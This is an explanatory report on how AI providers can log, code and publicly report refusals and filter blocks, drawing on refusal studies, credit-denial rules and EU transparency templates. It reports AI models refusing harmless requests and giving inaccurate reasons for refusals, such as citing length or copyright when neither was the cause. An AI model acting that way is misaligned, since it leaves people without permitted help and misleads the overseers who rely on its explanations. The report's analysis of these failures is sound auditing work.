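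A high overall refusal rate can still hide a failure on one risk. The questions a model should refuse have to cover 17 of the 31 risks, with at least 20 questions on each. A model could answer all 20 questions on one risk, refuse the other 480, and pass with 96%. The tests also don't check the reason for a refusal, so a model that declined a question about terrorism because it was "too long" would get full credit.

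For a provider outside China, the MLCommons names are probably the best starting point for the harm categories. The provider would need to give cyber harm its own value, rename the weapons category, and add the values for matters that aren't harms. The Chinese document is useful for checking the resulting list for gaps, especially because it lists kinds of discrimination in detail, but its first group reflects political rules that most other countries don't have.

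### When coders may use a residual

Every list needs a residual category, such as "other", because no one can foresee every event. But coders also use it when they are in a hurry, and the second kappa example shows how little information the codes retain when they do.

Coders should use the residual category only if they write down the closest category and a sentence on why it doesn't fit. A note such as "Closest: privacy. The request concerned a dead person's letters" takes a few seconds to write and gives a reviewer a basis for checking the choice. Software that makes a million decisions can't do this for each one, so the provider should write one justification for every filter rule that returns the residual category.

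Coders also need separate codes for three situations that a single "other" would merge. The coder may understand the event but find that no category fits, the record may lack the information needed to choose, or the provider may not yet have mapped one of its rules to the list, as YouTube said of its keywords in the EU's database. New categories would help only with the first. Von Recum and colleagues gave their annotators an "Unclear" label but removed it from the data used to train their classifiers, because it didn't describe a type of refusal. An auditor would want to keep it, since a large number of unclear records would suggest that the log leaves out information coders need.

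The provider should also set a ceiling on the use of "other". There is no research on the right level, but 5% of a service's interventions in a quarter would be a reasonable start. Exceeding the ceiling should trigger a review rather than a ban on further use, because a ban would make coders force awkward events into categories where they don't belong, and those errors are much harder to find later than events coded "other".

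Every quarter, reviewers would then read a random sample of residual events, whether or not the service had reached the ceiling. If a theme recurred, the provider would create a category for it, record the date, and either recode the older events or state that it hadn't. Otherwise a new category looks like a new kind of misuse, as Anthropic's `general_harms` would on a chart. Reviewers should also look for events that belonged in an existing category, which would suggest that the definitions or the coders' training need work.

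### Two lists of reasons for refusals

Two of the 2026 studies that coded how far responses complied also offer lists of reasons for refusing. *RefusalBench*, by Weidener and colleagues, has 16:

| Reason | What the response cites |
|---|---|
| `safety_policy` | The model's safety policies or guidelines |
| `dual_use_concern` | Possible misuse or use as a weapon |
| `biosecurity_concern` | A biological threat or a specific pathogen |
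| `capability_hedge` | Inability to do the task |
| `lack_of_information` | Missing context or data |
| `ethical_hedging` | An ethical problem, without a concrete harm |
| `legality` | Laws, export controls or other regulation |
| `professional_advice` | The need to ask a professional or review board |
| `privacy` | Personal information |
| `consent` | Missing consent from patients or research subjects |
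| `uncertainty` | Doubt about the answer |
| `stereotype_avoidance` | Generalisations about groups |
| `controversial_topic` | A sensitive topic, such as politics or religion |
| `copyright` | Intellectual property or licences |
| `outdated_knowledge` | The limits of the training data |
| `other` | Anything else; flagged for a spot check |

The AI judges, from NVIDIA, Cohere and AI21, also assigned a reason to each response, and the study reports the most common choice. The reasons overlap a good deal. A response might read, "My guidelines don't allow me to help modify this toxin, because it could become a weapon." It cites a policy, possible misuse and a biological threat, so the first three reasons all apply, and the list doesn't rank them.

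The judges' agreement score of 0.887 covers only the compliance ladder, so it doesn't show that they could handle such cases. They could have agreed perfectly on which responses were refusals and still disagreed about the reasons for them.

Li and colleagues use a much shorter list and apply it only to responses that don't comply. The shares below come from 2,461 refusals by 16 models.

| Rationale | How the response justifies the refusal | Share |
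|---|---|---|
| Ethics-based | The request is harmful, illegal or wrong | 70.2% |
| Bare | It gives no real reason | 23.0% |
| Policy-based | The model's rules or guidelines forbid it | 6.0% |
| Capacity-based | The model lacks the ability, access or information | 0.8% |

The researchers developed the scheme by coding 20 to 25 responses at a time over three rounds, discussing disagreements and revising the definitions after each round. Two researchers then coded 100 responses and chose the same rationale for all 77 refusals among them (κ = 1). An AI judge given the written instructions and 25 worked examples matched the final human label on 72 of the 77 refusals (κ = 0.860).

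The coders who reached perfect agreement had helped to write the rules. Another part of the scheme shows why that matters. Alongside the rationale, coders mark 11 optional features, such as an apology, sympathy or a statement of principle. The feature "normative suggestion" applies only if the response implies that the request is wrong, proposes something else, and presents the alternative as better. The two researchers agreed on it every time, but the main AI judge had a kappa of only 0.585, and a second judge identified only 6 of the 20 cases, coding the other 14 as ordinary alternatives. The researchers may have shared an understanding that their written definition didn't fully convey. A provider should therefore include at least one coder who had no part in drafting the list.

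The two studies report very different results for Anthropic's models. Weidener and colleagues assigned the code `safety_policy` to 2,218 of 2,223 refusals (99.8%) by four Claude models. Li and colleagues classified 92% of the refusals by one of those models, Claude Opus 4.6, as ethics-based and very few as policy-based.

The prompts were different, but much of the gap probably comes from the coding. When a service returned only a notice that it had filtered the content, Weidener and colleagues recorded `safety_policy` automatically, without asking the judges. In a follow-up test, most of the Claude refusals were of this kind. Li and colleagues left filter blocks out because they contain no words from the model. The 99.8% may mainly reflect Weidener and colleagues' rule for these blocks, though they suggest it reflects a small set of standard refusal texts.

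### Stated reasons and actual causes

Even perfect coding of a refusal's wording would establish only what the model wrote. A model produces its explanation the same way it produces the rest of its text, and the explanation may not describe the process that led to the refusal.

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) found that models gave several explanations for refusals that didn't fit the facts. They asked models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social and political topics and checked the results every two weeks. In the first run, GPT-4.1 refused 166 times and gave the text's length as the reason in 103 of those cases.

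They later tested that explanation by cutting such texts to 19,000 characters, about the collection's median length, and asking again. Some requests then succeeded, so length may well have been the cause of those failures. Others failed again with the same stated reason, even though the GPT models had repeated many longer texts.

Other reasons were doubtful too. The models sometimes cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licences allow copying with attribution. They also cited the end date of their training data, yet repeated other recent material. Error labels can also mislead. DeepSeek's service labelled some refusals `invalid_request_error` when the request was correctly formed, and only the accompanying message, "Content Exists Risk", indicated that the content was the problem.

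A decision record should therefore keep the stated reason separate from the cause. If a filter acted, coders can identify the cause from its log. If the model refused on its own, they should record the cause as "unknown" until someone changes the supposed cause and checks whether the refusal disappears. One retry isn't enough, because the same model can respond differently to the same request. GPT-4.1 had not refused requests for the article "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular checks, but when Dai and colleagues asked for it 100 more times, it refused 75 times.

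### A precedent from credit denials

US lenders have faced a similar problem for much longer. When a lender turns down an applicant, it must give the specific principal reasons under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), supplies a sample form with a checklist of common reasons.

According to the law firm Venable (2023), a lender that considers references only from banks and other deposit-taking institutions should write "insufficient bank references". The form's "insufficient credit references" would be too broad, because it suggests that the lender also considered references from elsewhere. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) concluded that lenders using AI or complex credit models may not rely on the form's checklist when its reasons don't accurately or specifically identify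 why they denied credit.

The CFPB withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, together with a 2022 circular on credit decisions that use complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The underlying duty remained, and the CFPB restated it in Circular 2026-03, issued on 5 May 2026. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the new circular holds lenders with such algorithms fully responsible for giving specific, accurate reasons. Regulation B itself changed on 21 July 2026, but the three main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination claims, discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, not denial notices.

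These rules don't apply to a chatbot's refusal to answer a question, where the stakes are usually lower. A lender also has to give applicants its reasons, whereas an AI provider may have good grounds for keeping the most precise reason in its internal record. But the same standard of accuracy works well for AI reason codes. Applied to the laboratory's question, `bio` has roughly the same flaw as "insufficient credit references" in the bank example, because it is true but broader than the actual reason. If a passage about keeping a pathogen alive in storage triggered the filter, the lower layer of the list should have a value for handling pathogens. If it doesn't, the coder should add the reason in words instead of picking the nearest value.

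The credit rules also make the company that chose the algorithm responsible for explaining its decisions. The CFPB's position is that a lender with an opaque credit model must still find out the reasons for a decision. The same reasoning would apply to a provider that says it can't give a narrower reason than its classifier's name because the classifier produces only a score.

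## The other fields a reviewable record needs

Suppose the log entry for the veterinary laboratory's interrupted answer contains the action codes `stop_midway` and `reroute` and the category "biological agents". Even if all three values are correct, an auditor couldn't review the decision from them alone. The auditor couldn't tell whether the filter scored the answer far above its threshold or barely over it, or whether an engineer had lowered the threshold the day before. If the provider has since replaced the filter, rerunning the text would test a different filter from the one that acted.

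### Ten questions about one decision

In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes lists ten questions that a reader should be able to answer from a decision record and the items it cites. Each question has to pass a removal test. It stays on the list if a record that covers only the other nine would leave a reader unable to do at least one of four things: explain the outcome, see its limits, work it out again or challenge it.

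The last two columns below come from Brandes's test of the EU's DSA Transparency Database. They show whether the database has a field for the answer and how many of 25 published statements of reasons gave a full answer.

| Question | Uses that need it | Field in the EU database | Full answers in 25 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What did someone assert, and who was it? | Explain, work out, challenge | Partial | 7 |
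| 2. Why was the matter in doubt? | Explain, see limits | None | 0 |
| 3. What material did the decider consider? | Explain, work out, challenge | Full | 7 |
| 4. Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | Full | 25 |
| 5. Which rule applied, and how? | Explain, work out, challenge | Full | 7 |
| 6. What was the outcome, and where and how long does it hold? | All four | Full | 25 |
| 7. What does the outcome not establish? | See limits | Partial | 0 |
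| 8. What must stay true for it to hold? | See limits, challenge | None | 1 |
| 9. Can someone work the decision out again? | Work out | None | 0 |
| 10. Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | Challenge | None | 0 |

Question 7 matters a great deal for AI filters because a biology block doesn't show that the technician broke a rule or meant to hurt anyone, but someone reading the log later could easily assume it does.

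Brandes also separates four properties of a record that people tend to run together.

| Property | What it means for the laboratory's record | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | The required fields exist, contain something and agree with one another | Software |
| Adequacy | The entries are specific enough for the four uses | A reader |
| Fidelity | The named filter really examined this text and gave this score | Someone with evidence from outside the record |
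| Merits | The filter should have blocked an answer about storing samples | Someone who knows the subject |

Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is adequate and true. A record can meet this standard even if the decision was wrong, and the record then lets a reviewer find the mistake.

### What automatic checks miss

Brandes tested how much checking can be automated, using a record format from one of his earlier projects. The format comes with a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a record must have. He invented three records, about a disputed dataset label, the release of an image, and a change to a clinical trial's registry entry, and generated 164 copies with one defect each. Schema validation checks only a record's structure. He added three checks for whether the fields required for the subject are present, whether the answers are blank, and whether related fields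 agree.

| Defect | Copies | Caught by schema validation | Caught by all four checks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required top-level field is missing | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| An answer to one of the ten questions is blank | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| A field required for that subject is missing | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| Two fields contradict each other | 30 | 0 | 30 |

These totals don't show how often validation would catch errors in a real log, because Brandes chose the defects and wrote the checks. Some individual records are more informative. Validation accepted one in which all 19 fields that should contain answers were blank. Five example records supplied with the format passed every check, although the records for a label dispute and a software approval gave the same generic route of appeal. Validation also accepted a record that falsely reported a split vote as unanimous. A reviewer could have exposed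 it only with a log written by someone other than the decider.

Brandes took a format from another source, the EU database. Its schema has fields that fully answer four of the ten questions and partly answer two, but none that answer the other four. Brandes then drew 25 real statements from 25 platforms, with 23 of the statements from 2 November 2026. In 18 statements, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, even though the schema has a field for that explanation. The number was 24 under a stricter reading that Brandes adopted partway through the work.

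Only one statement passed both readings. It named two permissions that a browser extension had requested but didn't use. Another platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty", which a check for blank fields would accept.

The evidence is limited. Brandes, the study's only author, used a language model to code the statements and checked its grades without an independent human coder. The study did not test whether readers do better with sufficient records. Twenty-five statements are far too few to support an estimate for billions of statements, although the result is consistent with the repetitive template texts that Kaushal and colleagues found in a much larger sample.

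### A minimum record for AI outputs

Many of the ten answers are the same each time a rule applies, so a provider can put them in a dated rule document and cite its version in each log entry. For the biology rule, the document would explain the safety margin, list what a block doesn't establish, give the grounds for an appeal, and state whether an auditor can rerun the filter. Each rule needs its own text, or the provider will end up with generic wording like that Brandes found in the example records.

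The entry itself then needs only what can vary. This is how it might look for the laboratory, with invented values.

| Field | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Time (UTC) | 17 November 2026, 09:14:22.3 | 17 November 2026, 09:14:23.1 |
| Request identifier | `req-7041` | `req-7041` |
| Attempt identifier | `req-7041-1` | `req-7041-2` |
| Model version | `model-a-2026-08-20` | `model-b-2026-03-02` |
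| Filter version | `bio-output-4.2` | `bio-output-2.9` |
| Stage | Output, after 180 tokens | Output, complete |
| Result of the check | Match | No match |
| Score and threshold | 0.62; blocks at 0.50 | 0.55; blocks at 0.80 |
| Action | `stop_midway` | `reroute` |
| Reason | Biological agents: pathogen handling | The refusal in `req-7041-1` |
| Ground and rule version | Provider's terms; biology rule, version 6 | Fallback rule, version 3 |
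| Code-list version | 2026-10 | 2026-10 |
| Human involvement | None | None |
| Route of appeal | Support form, with the request identifier | The same |

From this entry, an auditor can see that the interruption happened because a score exceeded the threshold, and can confirm in the rule document that it isn't a finding of misconduct. To reproduce the decision, the auditor would run version 4.2 of the filter on the same text and check for a score near 0.62, so the provider needs to keep old filters as well as old logs. The technician could challenge the block by quoting the request identifier and explaining that storing samples is routine work.

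Recording the score and the threshold also makes it easier to catch cases where a filter misapplied its own rule. Brandes built a record in which the decider had misapplied a rule about dates. No general check found the error, though a check written for that rule could have. Many filter rules are simple comparisons, so a provider can write such a check in one line of code and flag every entry in which the score passed the threshold but the filter reported no match. Providers shouldn't average scores from different filter versions, however, because 0.62 may not mean the same thing in each.

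#### Identifiers and versions

The attempt needs its own identifier because two models worked on one request. In Anthropic's sample reply, both attempts share one message identifier. Each entry in the list of attempts has a type, a model and token counts, but no time or identifier, so a deployer that wants to complain about the declined attempt has to describe it by its place in the list. OpenAI's safety alerts are better because they have separate identifiers for the alert, the request and the response.

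Model names also need care. When Anthropic's service switches models, the marker in the reply gives the exact identifier of the model that takes over, but it repeats whatever name the deployer sent for the model that first received the request. If that name is an alias that can point to different versions over time, an investigator may not be able to tell which version declined.

The table includes a version for the fallback rule because the choice of substitute model can also change. In Anthropic's default mode, the service chooses the substitute based on the refusal's category and the company's current recommendations, and the Models API doesn't list the routing for each model. A deployer can see which model answered but can't look up later why the service chose it.

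#### Times and people

Dates in a log can conflict if times are recorded without a time zone. This may be why, in two of the 25 EU statements, the date of the content was a day later than another date in the same statement. OpenAI avoids the problem by recording the time of an alert as the number of seconds since the start of 1970 in universal time.

The provider should also write the entry when the filter acts. Brandes suggests flagging any record created more than 24 hours after the decision, since a reader can't distinguish a late but honest explanation from a rationalisation. US courts apply a similar principle to government agencies. The Supreme Court restated in 2020 that judges review the grounds an agency gave when it acted. The agency can elaborate on those grounds later but can't add new ones. If a support worker finds a better explanation for the laboratory's block a week later,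 it belongs in a new dated entry linked to the original.

If a person was involved, the record should give their role, what they could see and whether they could change the outcome. "Human involvement: yes" is nearly useless because it could describe someone who read the whole conversation before deciding or someone who approved a queue of 500 flagged items without opening them. A staff number is enough to identify the person, and only people investigating a complaint need to know whose it is.

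### Changing codes without spoiling old records

The technician's record cites version 2026-10 of the code list. The provider may have published three more versions by the time an auditor reads the record. The auditor needs to look up what the code meant on 17 November, and can do so only if the provider follows a few rules.

A provider should never give a retired code a new meaning. It should date every addition, retirement and change of definition, and keep the old definitions available. If a code's meaning changes, the code should change too, even if the old name would still fit, because a reader will notice a new code on a chart but probably miss a footnote about a new definition. The dates also allow an automatic check, since an entry from November shouldn't contain a code that the provider retired in October.

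Each new version also needs a crosswalk. The next one shows four invented changes.

| Old value | New value | Change | Can software recode old entries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bio` | `pathogen_handling` or `toxins` | Split | No, someone has to read them again |
| `malware`, `exploits` | `cyber` | Merger | Yes, but the old detail disappears |
| `selfharm` | `self_harm` | New spelling, same definition | Yes |
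| `elections` | None | Retired | No, keep the old value |

Splitting a code causes the most trouble. Suppose the provider recorded 1,000 `bio` blocks in September, then split the code and recorded 700 blocks for pathogen handling and 250 for toxins in October. It can report that biology blocks fell by 5%, from 1,000 to 950, but not whether toxin blocks rose or fell. Applying October's proportions to September wouldn't help, because it assumes the proportions stayed the same, which is what the reader wants to know.

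Each record also needs the filter version, because the filter can change while the code list stays the same. After Anthropic narrowed its biology filter in August 2026, a fall in `bio` refusals could have come from the new filter, from a change in what users asked, or from both. The version lets an analyst see when the filter changed and, if the provider has kept some of the text, run both filters on the same sample.

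US health insurance offers a long-running precedent. When an insurer pays less than a doctor billed, it explains the difference with a claim adjustment reason code from a national list that a committee maintains. Each code has a start date, and retired codes stay on the list with a stop date so that anyone reading an old claim can still look them up. Code 16 is vague, covering claims that lack information or contain a billing error, so an insurer that uses it must add at least one remark code with more detail.

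A similar committee for AI codes would need auditors and deployers as well as providers, because providers alone would have little reason to keep a category stable when it makes their numbers look bad. It would also have a harder job than the insurance committee, because the subjects AI filters cover change much faster than the reasons for not paying a medical bill.

A correction should never overwrite the original record. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues. Most of those who saw record-keeping change their organisation thought the change was positive, but some respondents described colleagues who categorised events favourably or falsified records. In one account, people changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. A log that keeps both the original and the correction makes this harder, but proving that nobody has removed an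 entry requires outside evidence.

### Keeping less text

The text that the filter examined is often the most useful evidence for an auditor, but it may contain a patient's name, a company's secrets or someone's account of a crisis. *Record Sufficiency* does not cover redaction, retention or access control, so a provider has to settle these separately.

A record can keep less text by storing a *content hash*, a short fingerprint that software calculates from the text. The same text always gives the same hash, changing a single letter gives a different one, and nobody can turn the hash back into the text. For sticky routing after a fallback, Anthropic already stores a hash of the earlier part of the conversation and the name of the model that answered, but not the messages.

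In the laboratory's case, the provider could delete the text and keep its hash. If the laboratory later complained and supplied its own copy, an auditor could hash that copy and compare the two hashes. A match would show that the texts were the same, and the auditor could then run the filter on the laboratory's copy. If the laboratory had also deleted its copy, the hash would be of little use.

Hashes protect short or predictable text less well. Someone who suspects that a message contains only a phone number can hash every possible number until one matches. A provider can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the calculation and storing the key separately from the log. It also has to record exactly which text it hashed, because even an extra space would prevent a match.

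#### How long to keep each part

A single retention period for the whole record would be either too long for the text or too short for the codes. A provider could start with something like this:

- the text for 60 days, or until the end of any appeal or incident investigation
- the record without the text for two years
- published counts and old code lists indefinitely

The provider has to keep the text until the time for appeals has passed. If users have 90 days to complain but the provider deletes the text after 30, a reviewer may have nothing to check. The law can also require a retention period. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a six-month minimum for the logs of high-risk systems, a class that excludes most ordinary chatbots.

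Deployers shouldn't rely on the provider to keep every record. Anthropic keeps its routing decisions for only about an hour, so a laboratory that wants to explain a later change of model has to log it at the time. When a refusal interrupts an answer and no other model takes over, Anthropic advises programmers to discard the partial text. Discarding it makes sense for the conversation, but the deployer should first record where the text ended, because the user may have read and acted on it.

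#### Empty fields

Under zero data retention, the reason is the only null field in OpenAI's alerts, so an analyst can still use the type field to see what an alert was about, such as unintended access to data.

Anthropic uses null for refusals without a named category, while the other company's nulls reflect privacy settings. An analyst who combined their logs and counted the nulls would mix the two. A decision record should instead use explicit values such as `withheld`, `not_kept` and `not_mapped`.

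### Separate views of the same record

Brandes does not settle which of the ten questions a public record, such as an entry in the EU's database, should still answer. For AI outputs, three views of the record would cover most needs.

| Information | User | Auditor | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action and broad category | Yes | Yes | Counts |
| Narrow category | Unless it is sensitive | Yes | Counts, unless too few to protect privacy |
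| Rule and ground | The rule's name and a plain summary | Exact version | Summaries, and counts by ground |
| Models involved | Names | Exact versions | Counts by model |
| Request identifier | Yes | Yes | No |
| Route of appeal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Filter version, score and threshold | No | Yes | No |
| Text examined | Their own question and what they received | On request, with a logged reason | No |

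The laboratory's administrators would need slightly more information than the technician, such as the stage at which the block occurred and whether the laboratory's own documents had triggered the filter. Without it, they might spend a week rewriting instructions that had nothing to do with the block.

The provider should generate all three views from the same stored record. If it writes the user's notice separately, the technician may get one reason and the auditor another, and nobody will spot the discrepancy until a dispute. The notice can be less specific than the log, but the two shouldn't conflict.

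### Could detailed codes help people evade filters?

A provider might reasonably object that every extra field helps people get around its filters, the same worry that led Anthropic to hide a safeguard in Claude Fable 5. Some of that risk exists without any codes, because people can see when their requests fail. The broad category adds little, since someone who asked about a pathogen would already expect to see "biological agents". The exact passage that triggered a filter, the score and the threshold could reveal much more, and users can appeal without them, so the table leaves them out of the user's view.

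The right amount of detail also depends on the harm. Google can defend giving deployers a score for harassment, and Anthropic can defend giving none for biology, because evading a harassment filter once usually does far less damage than evading a biological weapons filter once. Neither company's documentation gives evidence of how much its codes help people evade the filters, so providers are mostly relying on judgement.

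Providers can also make repeated attempts costly. Anthropic does this by charging for some early refusals, and it also counts every refused request towards the customer's usage limits. The burden falls mostly on people who try thousands of times. A biologist with a harmless question also has to pay, but learns why the request failed.

If users get no category at all, honest ones can't tell a safety block from a commercial restriction and have less basis for reporting mistakes that the provider would want to fix. The objection justifies keeping scores and trigger passages from users, but not leaving them out of the log. A log this detailed would be valuable to a thief, so it needs tighter security than an ordinary error log. For the most dangerous subjects, a provider could also show the narrow category only in the auditor's view.

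### Logging standards

Providers have no finished international standard to follow when building such a record. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is a draft of ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for logging events in AI systems. Voting on the draft closed in February 2026, and by June it had only reached the final-draft stage, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). DIN, the German standards body, also lists the German version as a final draft on its project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

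In the 2025 draft, a log entry can include a time, the source of the entry, an event code, the data itself and a severity level. The event codes distinguish between events such as an error and a user overriding the system. They are closer to action codes than to reason codes, so a provider could fill in all five parts for the laboratory's block without recording why the filter acted.

The draft also requires logging functions to let readers trace connections between events where this is feasible and necessary to manage risk, which would cover the link between a refusal and its fallback. The technical documentation has to justify how the provider decides which events to log, describe its retention policies, explain what happens when the log runs out of memory, and specify the structure of the data.

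However, the draft tells organisations to choose which events to log according to risk. A provider that thinks only about dangerous answers might carefully log what its filter misses but ignore what it blocks by mistake, which users are most likely to challenge. To make its decisions reviewable, a provider should treat wrongful refusals as a risk too.

A European companion is at an earlier stage. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026, prEN 18229-1) went out for comment in May 2026. According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, it refers to the international standard and covers topics including monitoring after a product's release and what the instructions for use must contain. The plan is to harmonise it under the EU's AI Act, so that companies that follow it can be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

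Engineers may adopt OpenTelemetry's conventions sooner. OpenTelemetry is an open project that gives software makers common names for the data their programs report about themselves, so that one tool can read logs from many products. Its conventions for generative AI include names for model operations. The project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. Wang (2026) reported in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they were still marked as in development and had no official release as of 21 August.

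A provider can use the shared field names where they exist and add its own for others, such as the rule version and the appeal route. It should also note which version of the conventions each record follows. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* tells makers of existing tools to keep their current version as the default and offer the newest as an option, so two products could report the same event under different names for years.

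## Turning logs into regulatory and public reports

Suppose an AI service's log for one day covers 100,000 conversations, in which its models made 500,000 attempts to answer. In 200 of the conversations, filters blocked three attempts in a row as the software passed a question from one model to the next. Another model then answered in 180 of them. The company could truthfully report its "blocks" as 600 blocked attempts, 200 affected conversations or, assuming one person per conversation, 20 users who got no answer.

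| Question | Count | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often did the filters act? | 600 blocked attempts | 500,000 attempts | 0.12% |
| How many conversations did they interrupt? | 200 conversations | 100,000 conversations | 0.2% |
| How often did fallback fail? | 20 conversations | 200 affected conversations | 10% |
| How often did a user get no answer? | 20 conversations | 100,000 conversations | 0.02% |

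Engineers need the first and third rows to see how the filters and the fallback are working. A regulator comparing firms should ask for the number of affected conversations, because the number of blocked attempts depends on how often the software retries. If the provider removed one model from the sequence, the same 200 conversations would produce 400 blocked attempts, and its filters would seem a third less strict than before. A report on what users experience also needs the last row.

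None of these figures measures mistakes. To estimate mistakes, reviewers would have to read a random sample of blocks. If 60 of 100 sampled blocks had stopped harmless attempts, about 360 of the day's 600 blocks were probably wrong. The company could report that 60% of its blocks were mistakes, or that its filters wrongly blocked about 0.07% of harmless attempts. People call both the "false positive rate", so a report has to give the denominator. The denominator is also unclear in Anthropic's estimate that its hidden safeguard would affect 0.03% of "traffic", which could mean requests, conversations or users.

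An incident report must record each harmful event once, whether forty log entries relate to it or none do because every filter missed it. The report doesn't need to include a rate.

### The EU's report templates

The DSA requires companies to publish periodic totals as well as individual statements of reasons. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out two templates for reporting these totals, one for numbers and one for text. The templates apply to all intermediary services, the DSA's broad term for companies that transmit or store information for their users. Most services report once a year, and the very large ones every six months. Reports are due within two months of the end of the reporting period and must stay online for five years.

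A company can correct a report if it marks the new version and explains the changes. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, published its report for the second half of 2025 on 27 February 2026 and released a new version, *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026), on 1 April. Anyone who quotes Snap's figures should say which version they come from.

The instructions answer several counting questions that an AI provider would also face. If two people report the same video, the platform counts two notices. If one notice lists ten items and another lists one, the platform counts two notices and eleven items. A zero means something could have happened but didn't, while a blank means the row doesn't apply to the service.

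For moderation on a company's own initiative, the template has one sheet for illegal content and another for breaches of the company's terms. Each row is a category, and the columns give the number of measures, how many relied solely on automation, and how many led to each kind of restriction, from removing an item to closing an account. A decision record should also keep ground, category and action separate.

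The instructions also include a rule that Ranucci and colleagues found missing from the category list itself, on how to choose between a named category and the residual one. Companies must choose the most specific category that fits, and may use "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions" only when none of the 14 named categories describes the content better. For example, a platform that removes a post under its bullying clause must report it under cyber violence, even though the post also broke the platform's terms. Companies can add their own subcategories, but they must describe each one.

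This rule has been in force since July 2025, and the residual category was still the most frequent one in the DSA Transparency Database in September 2026. Platforms may nonetheless be following the rule, because it formally governs the reports, not the database, and the residual category is meant to include legal pornography and nudity.

#### Accuracy figures

Companies must also report three measures of how well their automated systems work. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that broke a rule, *recall* is the share of rule-breaking items that the system flagged, and *accuracy* is the share of all decisions that were right. Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures from the eight social media platforms' first harmonised reports. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.0000, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52.

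These figures can all be true together. Suppose 100 of 10 million posts break a rule, and the system catches 52 of them, misses 48 and wrongly flags 2 harmless posts. It makes 50 mistakes in 10 million decisions, so its accuracy rounds to 1.0000 even though it missed nearly half the violations. A system that flagged nothing would also round to 1.0000. Most requests to an AI service are harmless too, so a provider's accuracy figure would be almost useless without the other two.

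YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for users' content and 0.9996 for advertisements. The first figure is so low that it could reflect a very poor system or an unusual way of calculating recall. Under the template, platforms are supposed to explain each measure, and readers would need that explanation to judge which is more likely.

#### Problems in the first reports

A platform can publish a well-formatted report even when the underlying records are poor. Trujillo and colleagues scored X's transparency report 4.67 on a scale from 1 to 5, tied for the best of the eight platforms, but gave its statements in the database 1.00. X's report lists 388,095 actions taken after ordinary notices of illegal content, while the database has none. Snapchat has the opposite problem, with 1,755,538 such actions in the database but only 2,961 in its report.

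Submission delays also make it harder to compare periods. X submitted almost no statements in the first 56 days of the half-year, and its median delay between making a decision and submitting it was 30.9 days. An analyst who grouped X's statements by submission date would put many decisions in the wrong month. AI providers should count each intervention by the date it happened, even when a report or an appeal comes later.

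The user counts used as denominators can also be wrong. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. Trujillo and colleagues added every business in the country and a monthly average of 2 million foreign tourists to the population, and still found 1.65 reported users for every possible user. Dividing YouTube's Dutch removals by the reported 47 million would understate its removals per user.

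### How OpenAI uses the templates

OpenAI used the same templates for 2025. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, the video generator Sora 1, a developer forum, and GPTs, which are shareable versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions. The letter explains several choices that are easy to miss from the spreadsheets alone.

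OpenAI records warnings to users under "Provision of the service Suspension", so its total for suspensions includes people who kept full access. The template has no column for warnings, and its only columns for "other" restrictions concern visibility and payments.

OpenAI counts two actions when it removes an item and closes the account behind it, so it reports more actions than items. This may be allowed, because the EU's rule against double counting concerns categories, but a company that counted only the strongest action would appear to intervene less.

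The letter's method for response times is harder to defend. For a main category, OpenAI takes the median of the subcategories' medians, without weighting them by the number of notices. Suppose one subcategory has 1,000 notices and a median of 1 hour, and another has 2 notices and a median of 99 hours. The category's reported median would be 50 hours, even though OpenAI dealt with at least half of the notices in about an hour. If OpenAI logged the response time for each notice, it could calculate the true median.

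OpenAI also sorts each notice by what the person who submitted it alleged, as the template requires. This suits a count of complaints, but the notice totals for each category don't show how much content of that kind OpenAI's reviewers found.

Neither this letter nor OpenAI's report for 2024 mentions blocked answers. The 2024 report lists the actions the company takes, such as closing accounts, disabling links to shared conversations, hiding search results and removing GPTs from its public store. All of these apply to an account, something a user made or shared, or a web page, so they don't cover a filter that stops ChatGPT halfway through an answer.

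### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a *very large online search engine*, a status for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to PPC Land (2026), OpenAI had declared 159.1 million. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a newer figure of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September. Both figures count only people who use ChatGPT's search function.

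Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's reasoning. ChatGPT responds to users' prompts in several ways, including by searching the web, which makes it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. Its new duties begin four months after notification, around the turn of the year. OpenAI will then have to:

- assess risks to society each year, including illegal content and harm to minors, and take reasonable steps to reduce them
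- submit to an independent audit every year
- give regulators and approved researchers access to data
- keep a public archive of advertisements
- publish its transparency report every six months instead of once a year, with user numbers for each EU country

ChatGPT's status as a search engine still won't trigger some reporting duties. The template requires only very large *platforms* to report accuracy figures for each language and the number of moderators who speak it.

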